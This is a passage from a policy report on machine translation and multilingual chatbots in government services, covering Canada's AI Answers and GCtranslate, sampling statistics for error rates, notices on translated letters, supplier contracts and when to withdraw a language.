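| Answer in English | "You qualify if your income before tax is no more than $2,500 a month" | "Before tax" is missing |
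| Translate the answer | "不超过2500美元" (no more than $2,500) | "低于2500美元" (below $2,500) |

The error in the last row doesn't change the number, so a check that compares only figures would miss it. But the family is no longer eligible, because its income is not below $2,500. Someone comparing the Chinese answer with the English one could catch the change, and a back-translation might reveal it.

It is safer for the office's system to insert the limit from its current table into a reviewed sentence, just as a date is inserted into an appointment reminder. The chatbot would then write only the rest of the answer.

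The second step also depends on whether the office's website is up to date. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) describes passages that contradict each other because they use statistics from different years without giving the year. If an old benefits page is still online, the software may quote it accurately but mislead the mother.

### Must every language get the same answer?

Tests usually count any difference between answers in different languages as a mistake. *HerHealthEval* (2026) cites earlier studies in which equivalent health questions got substantially different recommendations depending on the language. But answers can agree and still be wrong, as when a chatbot gives last year's limit in every language.

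Correct medical advice can differ from country to country, as the hepatitis B example shows. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that two multilingual medical tests treat Spanish physicians' answers as correct in every language, with no input from doctors elsewhere. The opposing view is that answers should adapt to the language and culture of the person asking.

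A benefits office has to give the same limit, deadline and list of required documents in every language, because one law applies to everyone in the state, but it can vary the explanation. A newcomer may need to hear that applying is free and that a county office handles the claim, which a lifelong resident already knows.

### What governments have put online

Few American states offer a chatbot that answers questions about food benefits in Spanish. Rutgers School of Communication and Information describes a 2025 study of 56 SNAP websites, which found that 11 had a chatbot and only four of those supported Spanish. In an earlier review, Rivera and Singh (2024) found one Spanish chatbot that could not interpret the word "SNAP". New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for New Jersey's Public Services* (2026) reports that some states' chatbots handle nuanced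 eligibility questions poorly and perform inconsistently in Spanish.

Canada has published fuller results for AI Answers, an assistant it has been testing with visitors to the government website Canada.ca. The assistant writes its answers in English and then translates them, even when the question is in French. In CSPS's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026), a video from the government's school for public servants, the product manager explains that this gave the best accuracy across all languages. In early tests, answering directly in French produced more mistakes and more invented French web addresses, according to Canada.ca Experience Office's *Canada.ca AI Answers wasn't built in a day* (2026).

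The assistant draws only on government pages. It blocks messages that contain personal details. It allows three questions per conversation because long conversations tend to drift from the official text. Each answer comes with one link and a reminder to check it.

People asked 7,851 questions over three trials between June 2025 and January 2026, and evaluators scored about 30% of the answers. Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) reports accuracy of 94%, 95% and 96.7% in successive trials. In the last trial, accuracy was 96.9% in English and 96.1% in French. The product manager says ChatGPT scored about 56% on a standard set of Canada.ca questions, but he does not say which version his team tested.

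There is much less evidence for other languages. Questions in these languages made up 8.4% of the first trial, and their answers scored lower. After the team improved translation and search, evaluators in the second trial scored 94 answers in 22 languages, about four per language, and found a pattern similar to the one for English and French. If the assistant got one answer in five wrong in some language, it would still have a 41% chance of getting all four right.

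The system also stores an English version of each answer for evaluation. If the evaluators read that version, their scores do not cover the final translation, which is the only text the person sees. When someone asks in Punjabi, the link leads to an English page, so people who read little English will have the most trouble following the advice to check the answer.

No outside body seems to have published an audit of AI Answers. An audit would be useful because Canada's Auditor General found that a separate chatbot run by the tax agency gave incorrect or incomplete information most of the time, according to Ricochet's *Inside the black box reshaping Canada's benefits system*. The Government of Canada expects to launch AI Answers in the 2026–27 financial year, according to its design guidance.

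An office that wants to copy the Canadian design could test each language separately before launch, with bilingual caseworkers marking the final text rather than the English it came from. If one in five answers in a language is wrong, checking 14 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. If one in twenty is wrong, it takes 59 answers to reach 95%. The questions should include families with incomes just under, exactly at and just over the limit.

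## Telling people, counting errors and knowing when to stop

Tests before launch cover only the questions and letters that someone thought to try. After launch, an office learns of errors when readers report them or staff look for them. Readers are unlikely to report a translation error if they don't know they are reading a translation.

### What to print on the letter

A translator can write a notice once in each language, and the office can print it on every letter. A housing office might use this: "A computer translated this letter. The English original is on the back. The English is the official version, but you will not lose any right because you followed the translation. To talk to someone in Somali, free of charge, call this number."

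The promise about rights matters when the two versions disagree. Suppose the English gives a tenant until 12 March to appeal and the Vietnamese gives her until 21 March. She appeals on 18 March. If the notice says only that the English version counts, the office can reject her appeal, although she met the deadline in the letter she could read. One version has to be official, because a judge may need to know what the office decided. But the office should still accept her appeal, because it chose the software and the delay is only six days. If the law doesn't let the office extend the deadline, the office shouldn't make the promise, and a translator should check the date before the letter goes out.

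No study seems to have measured whether notices like this change what readers do. The Washington museum experiment casts doubt on whether a bare warning helps anyone who can't judge the text. Court and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that telling both sides about the software would probably make it work better, and texters who know that a machine is reading might well write more plainly.

Notices to staff vary in the same way. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026), which introduces employees to the federal government's translation tool, warns that it "may generate errors or inaccuracies". Public Services and Procurement Canada's slide deck *GCtranslate* is more useful because it prompts employees to consider whether an error could endanger someone's health, lead to a complaint or break the law on official languages. It lists internal meeting invitations as suitable for the tool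 and health advisories as documents in which an error could be serious.

An office can test its own notice cheaply by printing the warning alone on a random half of its letters and the warning with the phone number on the other half, then comparing calls and missed deadlines. If the results are the same, the notice mostly protects the office.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a translator checks n randomly chosen letters and finds no harmful errors. If the true rate of harmful errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that gives at least a 5% chance of a clean sample is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n unless n is very small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, the true rate could still be about 15% after 20 clean letters and about 1% after 300. If the translator finds one harmful error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so with one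 error in 300 letters the true rate could be about 1.6%.

The table covers a hypothetical office that sends 6,000 machine-translated letters a year in ten languages and checks 5% of the letters in each language. The table uses the exact formula because 3/n is too crude for the smallest samples.

| Language | Letters a year | Letters checked | Highest error rate that fits a clean sample | Time to send 300 letters |
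|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,600 | 180 | 1.7% | 1 month |
| Arabic | 900 | 45 | 6% | 4 months |
| Vietnamese | 600 | 30 | 10% | 6 months |
| Portuguese | 360 | 18 | 15% | 10 months |
| Russian | 240 | 12 | 22% | 15 months |
| Somali | 120 | 6 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| Haitian Creole | 80 | 4 | 53% | nearly 4 years |
| Tagalog | 60 | 3 | 63% | 5 years |
| Amharic | 20 | 1 | 95% | 15 years |
| Tigrinya | 20 | 1 | 95% | 15 years |

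A manager who combines the 300 error-free letters can truthfully report an error rate below about 1%, but that figure is almost no evidence of how accurate the Tigrinya letters are. If the office had drawn its 300 letters from the whole pile without regard to language, there would be a 36% chance that none was in Tigrinya. In that case, every Tigrinya letter could be wrong and the sample would not show it.

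Waiting doesn't help, because the supplier will replace the model long before 15 years are up, and the count will then have to start again. Some real services have numbers this small. According to the Government of Canada's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*, the federal Translation Bureau received five requests for interpreting in Indigenous languages that year. Five assignments without a serious error would be compatible with an error rate of 45%.

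The office could instead run old letters through the software and have a translator read the results. To get the limit for Tigrinya down to 5%, the translator would have to read 59 letters, which takes about seven hours at the average post-editing speed in Brewster's hospital study. Translating the year's 20 real letters from scratch would take less than six. For languages this rare, translating the letters takes less time than testing the software. The two take the same time at about 25 letters a year, so for Tagalog, with 60, testing is faster. Offices that use the same version of the same software can also pool their samples.

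### Errors nobody reports

Usually neither the reader nor the official who sent the letter can compare the translation with the original. In Context's article *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, someone from a translation company says, "You don't know what you don't know." Most errors are noticed only when they cause a problem, such as a locked door or a rejected form, and then the reader may blame herself.

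Complaints are therefore a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose 4% of the 120 Somali letters, or about five a year, contain a harmful error. If one reader in ten notices the error and one in five of those complains, the office will receive a complaint roughly once in ten years.

People should be able to complain to a person in their own language. They should not have to prove that the translation was at fault, since "I did what the letter said and they sent me home" is enough to start an inquiry. Clerks can also file a report whenever someone brings the wrong document or comes on the wrong day. People who fear the authorities may prefer to complain through a community organisation. The office can investigate these reports properly only if it has kept the original, the translation and the software version for each letter.

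Repeat-back checks find errors that nobody would report. Each month an interpreter could phone 20 people who received a translated letter, early enough to fix any mistakes, and ask what they think they have to do and by when. The office should ask some English speakers the same question about the English letter. If a third of them also get it wrong, rewriting the letter is a higher priority than replacing the software.

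Paid community speakers can audit letters that have already gone out, just as they check standard texts beforehand, and a qualified translator can then judge how serious any difference is. In a town with 40 Tigrinya speakers, an auditor might recognise the person a letter is about, so she should come from elsewhere and be bound by confidentiality. Planting errors in practice copies shows how many an auditor misses. If she finds eight out of ten, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 letters in which she found no errors is about 1.25% rather than 1%.

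### GCtranslate

Few translation tools operate in better conditions than GCtranslate, which Canada's Translation Bureau built for federal employees working between English and French and trained on its own translators' work. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the Bureau's parent department, began using it in June 2025, and five other federal institutions followed in September. According to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026), the wider roll-out began in April 2026 and should finish by March 2027.

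The government had a good reason to hurry. The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* reported in 2025 that staff were using insecure free products on potentially sensitive documents. In the Canada School of Public Service's video *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), an official says that employees had grown tired of waiting days or weeks for a translation and that her team "did not have the time" to go through all the usual approval steps.

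The Bureau testified, according to openparliament.ca, that its language professionals had judged the tool better than the ones employees had been using. Its slide deck reports user satisfaction above 90%, but this is weak evidence because people who use a tool to write in their weaker language have trouble noticing its mistakes. In one error shown in the deck, the tool translated "bin" as "poubelle", a rubbish bin, when the writer presumably meant another kind.

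In November 2026, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported a large number of errors in the tool's first six months. Semah (2026), in *Traduction*, an article in the Manitoba newspaper La Liberté, traces the story to Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster, and treats the errors as a sign of the gap between the technology's promise and what translators see every day. The error rate can't be calculated from the number of errors without knowing how many texts were checked. The tool translated more than 60 million words in its first three months, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025), so even a low error rate would produce many errors.

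The government's main assurance is a statement in its 2026 budget, reported by Semah, that a human revises every text before use. By then the tool had translated more than 400 million words. At the speed of Brewster's post-editors, about 75 words in seven minutes, revising all those words would take about 350 translators a year. Routine office prose is faster to revise than discharge instructions, but even at five times that speed the work would take 70 people a year.

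The official rules require much less. The Government of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* requires a professional translator to review high-impact texts, such as those for the public or for ministers. For other texts, a review is only "strongly recommended". The "revision" in the budget must therefore often mean that the employee who pasted in the text looked over the result. That may be good enough for an email between bilingual colleagues.

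The department made its statement two weeks before MobileSyrup's story, in reply to criticism of job cuts rather than of errors. The Bureau plans to shed 339 employees over five years. In The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026), a spokesman says it remains committed to quality and will keep enough staff to meet demand. The union replies that over 90% of federal translation is from English into French, so francophones suffer when quality falls. Canada's official languages commissioner, Kelly Burke, wants a qualified professional involved to avoid errors.

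These errors came to light in a country where millions of people read both languages, the law protects both, and a commissioner, a union and a national broadcaster all watch how the government uses them. A Somali speaker with a faulty letter from a housing office has none of these safeguards. Outsiders had to expose the errors in the English-French tool, so an office shouldn't assume its Somali letters are accurate just because nobody has reported a problem.

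### What to put in the contract

An office has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. The 911 centre in Ohio was running its service without any evaluation data. Model cards are short documents that record what a model is for and how well it did in tests. Court and colleagues point out that they have existed for years but that companies still seldom use them in commercial products.

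The contract should require test results for each language, dialect and script that the office's readers use, based on texts like the office's own. The results should include a count of serious errors as well as an average score. A result for "Arabic" is not enough if clients write Moroccan Arabic in Latin letters. If the supplier has no results for a language, the contract should say so, and the office can leave that language switched off.

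The supplier's contract needs a separate clause on model changes. The Canadian government plans to retrain GCtranslate periodically, which should improve it on average but may cause errors in text it used to translate correctly. A supplier should give notice of any change, say 30 days, and let the office run a fixed set of old letters through the new version first. Without notice, the office would be relying on samples that measured a version it no longer uses.

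The office needs to know where the supplier stores the text, for how long, who else handles it and whether anyone trains software on it. The Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* warns that the servers behind online tools are often abroad and may keep what users enter. The contract should also let the office keep its own copy of each original and translation. Even a good contract offers no protection if employees find the approved tool slow and go back to a free one.

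Liability is the hardest contract term to get. A supplier is unlikely to accept the cost of every translation error, and it can fairly argue that the office chose which letters to send unchecked. The office should still insist that the supplier accept liability for giving false test results, changing the model without notice or leaking a client's letter, because that argument doesn't apply to them. The office should accept responsibility to the reader in every case. Small towns that buy together will have a better chance of getting any of these terms.

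### When to withdraw a language

The Canadian notice includes a commitment to reassess the tool within two years, but no error rate at which a department has to stop using it. An office should write down its error limits before launch, when no budget depends on the software yet, and apply them to each language separately.

Suppose the office will accept harmful errors in 2% of its appointment letters, and a translator checks 60 in one language. It has to decide how many errors are too many:

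| Withdraw the language after | Chance of withdrawing it if the true rate is 2% | Chance of withdrawing it if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 errors | 34% | 99% |
| 3 errors | 12% | 95% |
| 4 errors | 3% | 86% |

Three harmful errors is a sensible limit here. Withdrawing the software for a language by mistake means paying translators for some weeks, while keeping bad software harms readers. For a language with 20 letters a year, one harmful error is enough reason to withdraw it, because sending those letters to a translator is cheap and proving that the software is bad would take years.

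If an error could have killed someone or cost them their home or their liberty, the office should stop sending that kind of message unreviewed in that language the same day, whatever the total error count. It should also withdraw a language when it can no longer find anyone to check the translations, when the supplier changes the model without notice, or when repeat-back calls show that readers understand the translation much less well than English speakers understand the original. The office can bring the language back once a new version passes the test the old one failed. Until then, it can use reviewed templates and telephone interpreters.

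Letters already sent are more urgent than the next ones. The office should pull every letter sent in that language since its last clean check, starting with those whose deadlines have not yet passed. An interpreter can phone those readers first.
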